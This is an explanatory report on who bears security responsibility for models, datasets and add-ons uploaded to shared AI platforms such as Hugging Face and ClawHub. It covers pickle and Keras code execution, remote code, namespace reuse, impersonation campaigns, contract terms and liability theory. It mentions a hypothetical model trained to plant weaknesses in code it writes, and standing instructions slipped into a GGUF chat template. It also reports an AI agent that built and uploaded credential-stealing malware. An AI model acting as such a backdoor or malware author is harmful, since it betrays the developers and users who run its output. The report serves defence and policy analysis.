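# Who is responsible for the security of user-uploaded models and datasets on shared AI platforms

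## How shared AI platforms work and how an uploaded file can do harm

A shared AI platform is an online service where people publish AI models, datasets and small applications for others to download and run. The largest is Hugging Face, whose site, the Hub, does for machine learning roughly what GitHub does for ordinary software. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the post announcing the chip maker's agreement to buy the company, reports that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that more than 200,000 companies also use it. Hugging Face's own documentation gives different counts of the same order of magnitude, with over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million applications.

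Hugging Face is much larger than its rivals. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, compared with 192,556 on OpenCSG and 68,736 on ModelScope, two Chinese platforms. A repository is the folder, with its full history, in which someone publishes one model, dataset or application. The study also counted 16 repositories at OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision software whose maintainers review every contribution before accepting it. Reviewing two million repositories that way is not feasible. Hugging Face lets anyone with an account publish and checks uploads automatically.

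### The parties

The uploader is the person, organisation or automated agent that publishes a file on the platform, and the downloader is anyone who takes the file from there and uses it. Siddiq and colleagues describe how uploaders, downloaders and the platform rely on one another. Downloaders trust a file because the platform is well known or the download count is high. The platform expects uploaders to publish with care, while uploaders expect the platform to isolate and verify files. A file can therefore go unchecked even when all three act in ways that seem reasonable to them.

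The maker of the loading library, the software that turns downloaded files into a working model, is less visible. Hugging Face makes one of the main loading libraries, Transformers, so the same company often both hosts the files and makes the software that loads them. Hugging Face's *Integrate your library with the Hub* also lists outside libraries that fetch files from the Hub directly, including spaCy and OpenCLIP.

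Scanner vendors supply software that inspects uploads for malicious or risky content. Hugging Face uses tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Cisco has announced that it will also scan every public file on the site with an updated version of ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program.

Cloud companies copy models into their own catalogues for customers to run. Platforms also copy repositories from elsewhere. In 2024 OpenCSG added a feature that let it mirror thousands of outside repositories automatically, and Siddiq and colleagues link that feature to a jump in new repositories containing custom code, which reached 3,863 in a single month. If an uploader fixes or withdraws a bad file, a cloud company's customers may keep running the old version until the company updates or removes its copy.

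### From upload to use

Suppose a university group has trained a model that transcribes Welsh speech and wants to share it. One member opens an account and creates an access token, a secret string that lets a program act as that account. By default, the token is stored in a folder on the member's computer, as Hugging Face notes in its guide to sharing models, and anyone who steals it may be able to publish in the group's name. The group decides what goes into the repository. Hugging Face's *Uploading models* lists saved weights, configuration files and "any other files".

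The weights can be many gigabytes in size. Git, the version-tracking system underneath every repository, handles files that large poorly, so Hugging Face stores them separately in its Xet storage system and leaves a small pointer file in the repository.

Each change to the repository triggers a ClamAV scan of every file, which can take a few minutes. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a missing badge can mean that a file is waiting to be scanned, is being scanned, or caused an error. A file can therefore appear in the repository before its scan has finished. If the scanner flags it, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file.

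The model now has a public page with a model card, which describes the model and its limits, and sometimes a box where visitors can try the model in their browser. Datasets get a viewer that displays their contents. The platform also hosts and runs applications (called Spaces on Hugging Face) that uploaders wrote. To show rows from a dataset or run an application, the platform's machines have to open a stranger's files as well as store them.

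A newspaper that wants to transcribe interviews finds the page and types one line of Python. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, that line downloads the weights and configuration, builds a model of the right shape filled with random numbers, and replaces those numbers with the downloaded weights. The library also keeps the files in a cache, a folder on the newspaper's computer, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. Caching saves time, but a poisoned copy can keep loading after the original repository is clean.

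The line of Python names a repository but not a version, unless the newspaper adds one, so the library downloads whatever the repository holds that day. For models that come with their own program files, Hugging Face recommends specifying an exact version by its commit hash, which identifies the repository's contents at a given moment, because the uploader may have changed the code since the downloader last looked at it.

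### Why a model file can contain a program

A model's weights are numbers, and running the model also requires a program that defines how many layers it has, how they connect, and how to convert speech or text into numbers. File formats differ in how much of that program they include and how they store it.

Pickle, a Python format long used for models, saves an object as a list of steps for rebuilding it, and Python follows those steps when someone opens the file. One step can fetch a named function from the Python installation on the machine, and another can call that function with arguments the file supplies. A pickle cannot include new functions, but it can call Python's built-in `exec`, which runs any text as a program. An attacker can therefore put a program in the file as text and have the pickle call `exec` on it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates an attack with a file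 that holds one harmless sentence. After a short addition, opening the file prints a taunt on the screen and then loads the sentence as usual. Because the original content still loads, a victim who only checks that the model works would not notice the attack.

Hugging Face lists the functions that each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones, but it warns that this method is not foolproof and that users are responsible for checking a file's safety. The format has been hard to phase out. The security company Trail of Bits still considered it a danger to both those who host models and those who download them in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). PyTorch, one of the main toolkits for building models, has a restricted mode that accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values from a pickle file. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security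 of Loading Machine Learning Models* that the documentation for XGBoost, a library for a different family of models, still recommends ordinary pickle for some kinds of joint training.

Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove the problem. A safetensors file consists of a header of at most 100 megabytes, which gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. It contains no instructions to execute, so loading one "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine", according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found some imprecision in the format's specification but no critical flaw that led to code execution. Safetensors had become the default format on the Hub by 2026, when Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* announced that control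 of the project was moving to the Linux Foundation.

A format made of plain data can still be unsafe. Keras, another toolkit, describes a model in JSON, a text format for structured data. Digregorio and colleagues wrote a Keras file that named `subprocess.run`, the Python function that starts other programs, as if it were a layer of the network. Keras looked up the function and called it while loading the file. The developers responded by limiting which modules a file could name, but the researchers got round that limit by misusing functions inside Keras itself, until a further fix prevented this too. Google's security team, which handled some of the reports, told the researchers that "models are code". Safetensors protects its users because the format can express very little, whereas a Keras file can describe a whole working model, which the loading library has to turn back into something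 that runs.

GGUF, a single-file format for running models on one's own computer, lies somewhere in between. The weights are often rounded to fewer digits so that they fit. Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes the contents as metadata and weights. The teaching site VIPS also lists the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces the model can process, and a chat template, which arranges the user's messages and any standing instructions into the text that the model reads. Opening a GGUF file doesn't involve pickle. But an uploader can slip a standing instruction into the template without changing any weights, so a downloader who compares only the weights will find no difference.

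Safetensors has a different gap because the file holds the model's numbers but not the program that combines them. The loading library already includes that program for common designs, but the uploader of a new design has to supply it as Python files in the repository. These files are called remote code, and the library downloads and runs them if the user or a default setting allows it. Digregorio and colleagues write that formats that store only weights shift the trust problem elsewhere. A safe weights file can come with a Python file that does anything its author likes, with all the permissions of the person who loads the model.

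Siddiq and colleagues found files of this sort in 36,697, or 1.74 per cent, of the Hugging Face repositories they counted. They identified the files by tags and file names, so the figure includes repositories whether or not their code is malicious. The share is small but includes prominent models. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model whose release in January 2025 led to many adaptations.

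In Transformers, remote code is supposed to run only if the downloader sets an option called `trust_remote_code`, but flaws in the library can undermine this protection. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241 python-transformers* (2026) describes a flaw in how one version of Transformers loaded LightGlue, a model for matching images. The library read the setting from the repository's own configuration file, so an attacker could allow remote code even when the user had explicitly refused it. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a milder problem, in which the library saved one type of program file to the user's disk before asking permission. It did not run the file without consent, but the file stayed in the cache after a refusal, where a later, trusted load might use it.

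### Four kinds of harm

Uploads can harm different people in different ways, and a measure that stops one kind of harm may do nothing to stop another. A single upload can also cause more than one kind of harm.

The most familiar harm comes from code that runs on the downloader's machine. For example, a student might download a summarising model stored as a pickle file. When the student opens it, a hidden instruction sends their saved access token to a stranger, and the model then summarises articles as expected. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research that found 91 malicious models during three months of monitoring Hugging Face. An uploader with little security training may also cause harm unintentionally, by publishing clumsy loading code that somebody else later finds a way to exploit.

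A file can instead attack the platform when the platform processes it. For example, an attacker uploads a dataset with a command hidden in its settings. When the platform's preview service opens the dataset to display a few rows, it runs the command and gives the attacker the passwords it uses to reach other customers' private files. Downloaders could not have prevented this by being careful, because nobody downloaded the file. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was this kind of attack.

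An uploader can also pass off a model as someone else's. A stranger copies the Welsh transcription model, alters it, and publishes it as a faster version from an account whose name differs from the university's by one letter. The newspaper gets bad transcripts and wrongly blames the university. Siddiq and colleagues describe a more dangerous variant in which the altered copy also contains malicious remote code, and a still worse one in which the attacker hijacks the real account, so that even the account name is correct. The newspaper lacks provenance, a checkable record of who made a file and from what. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes with a cryptographic key, but cautions that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe.

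Finally, a model can load safely and still behave badly, or its maker can build it for misuse. For example, a maker could train a programming assistant to leave a small weakness in any login page it writes, then upload it as a safetensors file with no remote code. Every malware scanner would correctly pass the file, because the fault is spread over billions of numbers in the weights and the file contains no malicious instructions. To find the fault, someone would have to run the model, think to ask for a login page, and test the result. When a model is built for misuse, the downloader may not be a victim. A fraudster who downloads a model tuned to write convincing letters from banks gets what was advertised, and the people who lose money may never have heard of the platform.

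## What it means to be responsible for an uploaded file

People who argue about who was responsible for a malicious file often mean different things by "responsible." The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with the story of a drunken sea captain who lost his ship, which *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* retells. The captain was responsible for the ship because keeping it safe was his job, and he was responsible for its loss because his drinking caused it. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits Hart and the philosopher Joel Feinberg with showing how badly earlier writers had confused these senses. Those writers slipped from one sense to another, sometimes within their own arguments, so implausible claims went unnoticed.

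### Four senses of the word

Someone may be responsible for the harm an uploaded file does because they caused it, or because they had the security duty, which is the task of preventing it. They may bear liability, a legal obligation to pay for the harm or answer for it in court. Or they may be accountable, which Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines as having to explain one's conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and possibly facing consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, or a single person such as a journalist.

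These kinds of responsibility can fall on four different parties. Suppose a stranger uploads an altered copy of the Welsh transcription model, with hidden code that sends audio files to a server abroad. The newspaper pays a contractor to check all software before reporters use it, and the contractor approves the model without looking at it. The stolen recordings reveal the name of a confidential source, who sues the newspaper for breaking its promise of secrecy and wins. A parliamentary committee then summons the platform's chief executive to explain why the copy stayed online for three weeks after the first complaint. The stranger caused the harm, the contractor had the security duty, the newspaper is liable and the platform is accountable.

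In a real case, the newspaper might recover some of its money from the contractor, and the platform might have had a security duty of its own. The uploader might also be an automated agent, which can cause harm but cannot pay damages or appear before a committee.

Accountability can begin before anyone has established liability. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan questioned Hugging Face about reports that people were using applications on its site to make sexual deepfakes of women and children. She did not cite any court ruling against the company. She asked how it had reviewed the applications before they went public, and what part Hugging Face, the application's operator, the model's developer and any outside service provider each played in preventing misuse. She set a deadline of 20 August, but the letter was only a request,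 so the likeliest penalty for ignoring it was bad publicity. Bovens counts such informal consequences as part of accountability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that asking only who must pay leaves out much that is useful. A judgment against the newspaper would compensate its source, but the next newspaper still would not know whether to check a model itself or rely on the platform.

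### What Hugging Face's terms settle

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) are a contract between the company and each user, and deal mainly with liability. They still carried an effective date of 15 September 2022 when ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies, last captured them on 21 October 2026, although the wording had changed since 2022. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Hugging Face renamed a paid support tier in March 2026 and restored the old name in May. The May version kept the clauses on removing content and limiting liability.

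Under Hugging Face's contract, uploaders are "solely responsible" for what they post, and they promise that it is neither misleading nor unlawful. Downloaders use files at their own risk and are also "solely responsible" for any resulting damage. Two people cannot both be solely responsible for the same stolen password in the ordinary sense, so the clauses are consistent only if each describes one user's position towards Hugging Face. If either user complains, the company can reply that it is not responsible for the loss.

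An account holder is also responsible for whatever anyone does with the account. If someone steals the Welsh group's access token and uses it to publish a poisoned model, the group is responsible to Hugging Face for it. The group must indemnify the company, which means covering its costs if a third party sues over the upload.

Hugging Face provides its services and all content "as is", with no warranty that either will be secure or free of viruses. Neither Hugging Face nor the user is liable to the other for indirect losses, which under the contract include lost data and lost profits. For other losses, each side's total liability is limited to what the user paid in the twelve months before the claim, or to $50 for a free service, however much damage a file does.

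The cap does not apply to fraud, gross negligence, recklessness, or wilful or criminal misconduct. Gross negligence is much more serious than ordinary carelessness, so the cap would probably still apply if an engineer forgot to update a scanner. Because the exceptions come directly after the cap and refer to "this limitation", the company's lawyer could argue that they lift only the cap, and that even a grossly negligent platform owes nothing for lost data. A court might refuse to enforce so broad a reading.

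The cap protects users as well as the company. The list of exceptions does not include the duty to indemnify, so on a literal reading a careless uploader with a free account might owe Hugging Face no more than $50. Someone who uploaded malware on purpose would lose that protection, but is the least likely to have given a real name.

Hugging Face may remove any content at its sole discretion if it has "a concern", and may close accounts without giving a reason. The contract does not require it to use these powers or to check any public file. For private repositories, it does promise to use "reasonable and appropriate measures" to keep the contents confidential.

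Disputes go to courts in New York City under New York law, and a user must sue within a year of the event behind the claim. A downloader who discovers after fourteen months that a cached model stole a password on its first day may be too late to sue. Large customers can negotiate their own agreements, which take precedence over the standard terms.

### What a contract cannot settle

A contract ordinarily binds only the people who agreed to it, and the newspaper's confidential source never accepted Hugging Face's terms. Hugging Face and the uploader cannot normally limit the source's claim to $50 by agreeing to it between themselves, even though the cap is meant to cover liability to "any third party". If the source sued Hugging Face and won, the indemnity would let the company recover the money from the uploader, but this helps only if the company can find the uploader and the uploader can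 pay.

The terms also do little to settle disputes between uploaders and downloaders. Each has a contract with Hugging Face, but they have one with each other only if the uploader attached a licence to the file. The uploader's promise not to mislead is made to the company, so a deceived downloader probably could not sue over it.

Some downloaders may not have agreed to the terms. Hugging Face treats anyone who uses its services as having consented, but a court might hesitate to apply that rule to someone who ran one line of Python from a tutorial without opening an account or visiting the site. Customers who get a copied model from a cloud company's catalogue are even further removed from Hugging Face and its terms. Private terms also cannot cancel duties that a statute imposes.

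Even a clear contract only records who bears losses under the terms that Hugging Face offered and users accepted. Whether those terms divide losses well depends on who should have the duty to provide security.

### Four grounds for assigning a duty

It seems unfair to blame people for what they could not have prevented, so a natural place to start is with what each party controls. Uploaders decide what goes into a file, and the platform decides whether it stays online and what warning appears beside it. Downloaders choose whether to open it and on which machine. An uploader's control shrinks after publication. Making a repository public on Hugging Face gives every user an irrevocable licence to copy it, and the company does not promise to delete other people's copies even when an account closes. A university group that finds a mistake a month later can correct the original but cannot recall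 the copies.

Responsibility can also be assigned according to who knows about the file. Uploaders ought to know most about what a file contains, but they may not realise that a pickle file can run code, and malicious uploaders will not disclose what their files do. The platform knows less about any single file but can compare thousands. It might notice that forty new accounts have all published the same odd program, a pattern no individual downloader could see.

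A platform can also learn that a file is harmful when somebody complains. Gorwa and Veale (2023) recount in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* how the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from an extremist message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face in 2022. The company had no content policy that covered it. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the model but suggested that it could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the tools that let visitors run it easily. Staff eventually blocked access completely. It is hard to fault Hugging Face for not anticipating this upload, but the company could not claim to be unaware of the problem once users had described the model's racist output on its discussion page.

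A third argument is that those who profit from a risky activity should bear its costs. Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, according to Huang, and presumably a good part of what it is buying is a catalogue that users filled largely without payment. A company of that size can also absorb a loss that would ruin a hobbyist. But profit is a better guide to who can afford to pay for a harm than to who could have prevented it. The argument also applies to a business that builds a product on a free model, which may earn far more from the model than the platform does.

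The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* explains the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay to prevent it. That party, also called the "cheapest cost avoider", need not be at fault. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* describes three kinds of cost that he wanted the law to minimise together. Primary costs are the injuries themselves plus the precautions against them, secondary costs depend on how widely a loss is spread, and tertiary costs are those of running the legal system.

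Suppose 2,000 people download a model and each spends ten minutes checking it, for a total of about 333 hours. If a specialist at the platform could check the same file equally well in five hours, a single central check would save about 328 hours. At those rates, the central check takes less time for any file with more than 30 downloaders, because 30 ten-minute checks also take five hours. But many downloaders probably check nothing. The platform's five hours would then be extra work, worthwhile only if the check prevented enough harm.

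Calabresi's other costs also favour holding the platform responsible. It can spread a loss across its paying customers, which a student cannot do. Suing one known company is cheaper than tracing an anonymous uploader through several countries.

### Objections to putting the duty on the platform

The platform would have to check every file, including the many that almost nobody downloads. Spending five hours on each of Hugging Face's 3 million models would take 15 million hours, or a year's work for about 7,500 people at 2,000 hours each. That excludes datasets, applications and every later change to a file. If a model had only three downloaders, half an hour of their own time would replace five hours of the specialist's.

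The cost argument supports cheap automated scanning of every file and human review of those that become popular. This leaves a gap, because an attacker may need only one victim. A poisoned model aimed at a single bank could succeed after three downloads, too few to prompt human review.

The platform also does not know how people will use each file. Gorwa and Veale stress that people can use models in ways that neither the uploader nor the platform expected. A transcription model that mishears one word in twenty may be fine for a podcast but dangerous in a hospital, and only the downloader knows which it is for. This objection has little force for malicious code, because a program that steals access tokens is harmful however the downloader planned to use the file.

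Even misuse can be predictable across a large group of users. Hassan's letter to Hugging Face describes an experiment by AI Forensics, a technology watchdog, which set up its own image-editing applications on the site without advertising them as sexual and found that 73 per cent of the requests they received were sexual. After that result, Hugging Face could expect many visitors to make sexual requests, even though it could not have known what any one visitor would ask for. The company reportedly replied that filtering requests across the whole platform was not technically possible, and Hassan asked what it had tried.

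Another worry is that checks by the platform make downloaders careless. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans uploads. The sample was small, and the researchers asked about comfort without observing behaviour. Feeling more comfortable is reasonable if the scans catch some attacks, but it becomes dangerous when people take a scan to mean more than it does. The same researchers found that Hugging Face had labelled two of their test attacks "Safe" when none of its scanners supported the format. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also points people towards the scans in its guide *Hugging Face*, where it says that users can see safety results before downloading.

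*Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, analyses accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows what precautions cost the other. Neither can then predict which of them a court will name as the cheaper avoider. Care by either party makes an accident less likely, and so lowers the risk of liability for both. Because each bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, both take too little care. A platform and its downloaders are in much the same position if nobody has said beforehand which of them should check a file. Calabresi's test therefore works better for assigning duties in advance than for a court to apply after the damage.

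### The shared responsibility model of cloud computing

Cloud companies assign security duties in advance. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. Amazon protects the buildings, machines and networks. A customer who rents a bare virtual computer must update its operating system and set up its firewall. A customer who uses Amazon's file storage service leaves the operating system to Amazon but still decides who may read the files and whether to encrypt them. Some tasks fall to both, such as patching, which Amazon does for its infrastructure and customers do for their applications.

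This division of responsibility suits some of what Hugging Face does, such as hosting private repositories. The platform can secure the storage, while the university group guards its access token and chooses its members. If the group loses its token, its own files are the first at risk.

Public repositories are different because the uploader and downloader are both users of the platform and usually strangers to each other. Amazon's model makes customers responsible for their own data, and they have good reason to take care because they suffer from their own mistakes. On a public model platform, the downloader suffers the damage from a file the uploader controls. The stranger who poisoned the Welsh model loses nothing when a newspaper opens it. The newspaper cannot inspect how the stranger made the file, and it has no settings that would correct the stranger's conduct. Applying Amazon's model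 to public repositories would require separate duties for uploaders and a way to enforce them against people who may be anonymous.

Hugging Face used the phrase "shared responsibility" more loosely in a post about its partnership with the cloud security company Wiz, applying it to the move away from pickle. The company had considered banning the format or doing nothing, but chose to keep allowing it while adding scans, warnings and a safer alternative. It complained that large technology and security firms had contributed little and left it to do most of the work. Unlike Amazon, it did not set out who must do what. An appeal for everyone to help may encourage some uploaders to convert their files, but each party can still hope that another will act, which is the problem Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa describe.

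The post also advises downloaders to "know the contributor" and to use only models from trusted sources. This is difficult on a site where anyone can open an account. Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, but the badge has the same limit as a signed upload. Siddiq and colleagues point out that it confirms an organisation's identity but does not mean that anyone has audited its files.

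## Uploaders: who they are, what they vouch for and how it can be checked

Anyone with an email address can open a free Hugging Face account in a few minutes, under almost any unused name. The company does not ask ordinary users to prove who they are. It advises downloaders to know the contributor, but those who try often have only an account name, a download count and whatever the uploader wrote on the model's page. In 2026 attackers produced misleading account names, download counts and model pages.

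### Malice, carelessness and research

Malicious uploaders know what their files do and choose to publish them, so they clearly deserve the blame. They are hard to hold accountable, because after Hugging Face deletes their files and closes their accounts, they can open new accounts for free.

On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model on Hugging Face with files that stole passwords and keys. The uploader was an AI agent, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Fourteen seconds after publishing the model, the agent ran it on its own machine and so posted its own API key and database password online. Five hours later the same account returned under a new name with another malicious model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. Most anonymous uploaders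 leave less evidence than this agent, whose leaked keys may help investigators find whoever ran it.

Careless uploaders are easier to reach than malicious ones and have done less wrong. A student's pickle file may be harmless, but it encourages downloaders to keep opening pickles from strangers. A leaked access token can do more damage. In late 2023 the security company Lasso found more than 1,500 working Hugging Face tokens in public code, some of which gave control over large companies' repositories. Attackers also exploited users' tokens in the July 2026 intrusion.

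It seems fair to expect even a hobbyist to take precautions that require only a few minutes, such as publishing in safetensors, keeping tokens out of public files and cancelling any token that leaks. A university or company can do more, for example by limiting who may publish in its name. Making hobbyists pay for strangers' losses would probably lead many to stop sharing their work.

Security researchers also upload working malware to find out what platforms and their customers fail to catch. Some of the about 100 worrying models that JFrog flagged on Hugging Face in 2024 may have been other researchers' tests, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

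Outsiders cannot always tell a test from an attack. In March 2026 an account called LQCTestingSpace published what it claimed was a version of Qwen2, a family of open models from Alibaba. The account's name suggests a test, but the repository held no weights, only a small pickle file that gave a server in Singapore control of any machine that opened it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) recorded 108 downloads in three days before Hugging Face removed the model.

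A researcher can avoid this by using a harmless payload, such as one that prints a line of text, and by deleting the file afterwards. Warning the platform beforehand might spoil a test of its scanners, but a clear label on the page would at least warn people. If researchers skip these steps, the platform can reasonably treat them as attackers.

### Impersonation

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. An account called Open-OSS then published a fake version, which the security company HiddenLayer found on 7 May. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. Unlike the original, the fake page told visitors to download the repository and run a program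 from it. The program displayed made-up training results while a function disguised as a file check fetched commands from a public web page. On Windows, those commands installed software that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count is therefore a poor estimate of how many people ran the program.

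Hugging Face removed the repository quickly, by the morning after HiddenLayer found it, but it had already recommended the fake to visitors through its own ranking. OpenAI could have watched for copies of its model, but only Hugging Face could see hundreds of similarly named accounts promoting a new page and keep that page out of the ranking. There had also been an earlier sign on 24 April, when an account called anthfu uploaded six repositories containing nearly the same program, which fetched its commands from the same web address.

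The fake Qwen2 models that the company Pluto Security reported in October were harder to remove for good. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 repositories from seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. The campaign began in September and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The attacker presented the files as small models for testing. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. If the user allowed remote code to run, a script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, disguised as part of the operating system.

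After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts behind the first wave. Several days later, 19 more repositories appeared. By 31 October Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but another account's copy was still available. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. That is not much for 32,000 downloads, which fits the researchers' warning that a download does not necessarily mean an infected server. They did not establish who the attacker was.

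Closing accounts one at a time also works badly against bulk publishing. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes a campaign that advertised fake game cheats through 3,501 Spaces on Hugging Face and 1,559 repositories on GitHub. One of the installers contained password-stealing software.

A platform that lets people publish anonymously cannot expect the threat of punishment to deter them, so it has a greater duty to limit what new accounts can do. It could keep them off the trending list for their first few weeks, or cap how much they publish. The Welsh university group would lose some early publicity under such rules but could still share its model.

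### ClawHub's prolific publishers

ClawHub, another open platform, tried a weak version of such a limit. It is a registry of skills, or add-ons, for a self-hosted AI assistant called OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload a skill.

That did not keep attackers out. The security company Koi (2026) found skills with professional-looking instructions to install another program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot scan. On a Mac, the instructions led to Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Twenty-nine of the skills had names that imitated ClawHub's, such as "clawwhub".

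Counts of malicious skills range from 314 to 1,184, largely because researchers counted different things. Koi examined the whole registry in early February 2026 and found that 341 of its 2,857 skills (12 per cent) were malicious. By 16 February Koi's count had risen to 824, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8 per cent.

VirusTotal's (2026) count of 314 covers a single account, hightower6eu. The security company Acronis counted 575 skills from 13 accounts, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub*. Of these, hightower6eu had published 334 and sakaen736jih 199, together 93 per cent. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* gives the highest total, at least 1,184, because it covers every malicious skill known to have appeared on ClawHub, including those no longer there. It attributes 677 to hightower6eu.

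These totals overlap, so adding them would count many skills more than once. Names such as "cllawhub" and "polytrading" appear both in Koi's list and in OpenSourceMalware's list of hightower6eu's skills. It is less clear why Antiy counted 677 skills for the same account and Acronis counted 334, but Antiy may have included deleted or repeated uploads that Acronis left out. By either count, that one account published more than half of the malicious skills.

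A weekly limit on uploads per account would have made this much harder. At ten skills a week, hightower6eu would have needed 34 weeks to publish the 334 that Acronis found. The attacker could have published them all in one week from 34 accounts, but each would have needed its own GitHub account.

ClawHub's developers instead turned to scanning. According to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, VirusTotal now checks every skill, and ClawHub blocks any that VirusTotal finds malicious. Daily rescans are meant to catch skills that an update has made harmful. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

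### When an abandoned name gets a new owner

A Hugging Face account name can mislead even when it is the one the downloader wanted, because anyone can register the name again after its owner deletes the account. Software usually fetches a model by its account name followed by its model name, so the account's new owner can upload a different model under the same name. Unit 42 calls this attack "model namespace reuse."

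Suppose the Welsh group publishes its model as WelshSpeech/transcriber, and the newspaper's software downloads it by that name every night. When the group's funding ends, it deletes its account and the downloads start to fail. A stranger then registers WelshSpeech and uploads an altered model called transcriber. The newspaper's software downloads the altered model, and the newspaper may assume that the fault has been fixed.

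A transfer is even harder to notice. If the group moves its model to a new university account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the newspaper sees no interruption. If the group then deletes the old account, a stranger can register that name and upload a model to it. The stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect, and the newspaper's software switches to the new files without showing an error.

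Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services with catalogues of models from Hugging Face. Its researchers looked for models whose original accounts no longer existed, registered some of those account names and uploaded models that opened a connection back to the researchers' machines. Both services ran the uploaded models. The researchers reached only an isolated container on Google's service, but on Microsoft's they obtained the permissions of the system running the model, which could give an attacker initial access to a customer's cloud account. They also found reusable account names in the catalogue of Kaggle, Google's data science site, and in thousands of open-source projects.

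The former owner could prevent this by keeping the empty account open, which costs nothing. It is reasonable to ask this of an organisation that is still running, but the protection is too weak to rely on, because someone closing an account may never have heard of the attack and a bankrupt start-up may have nobody left to think about it.

Cloud companies have a stronger duty, because they choose which models to offer and earn money from running them. Google had marked the affected models as verified for use on its service. Customers may not realise that the files come from Hugging Face. However, a cloud company can protect only its own customers, and the open-source projects would remain exposed.

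Hugging Face can protect everyone at once, because it decides whether a deleted name becomes available again. GitHub already retires the names of some popular repositories when their owners leave. Hugging Face could let a newcomer take an old account name but block the model names that were once published under it. Newcomers would lose very little, so by Calabresi's test Hugging Face should bear the main duty.

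After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking their deployment. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it reports no comparable fix from either and warns that the risk still exists.

### How model signing works

A repository's name shows which account controls it today. A digital signature can show who vouched for a file, wherever someone has copied it since. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group under the Linux Foundation, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models. It can use Sigstore, a free public service that saves uploaders from having to guard a long-term secret key. If the Welsh group signed its model this way, the process would run as follows:

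1. The tool computes a hash for each file, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different hash. The tool lists the hashes in a document called a manifest.
2. A member of the group logs in with an existing account, such as one from the university. Sigstore confirms the login and issues a certificate that links this identity to a new temporary key. The certificate expires within minutes.
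3. The tool signs the manifest with the temporary key and then discards the key, so nobody can steal it later.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that is designed to make tampering obvious. The record shows that the member signed while the certificate was valid. The group can also search the log for signatures it did not make.
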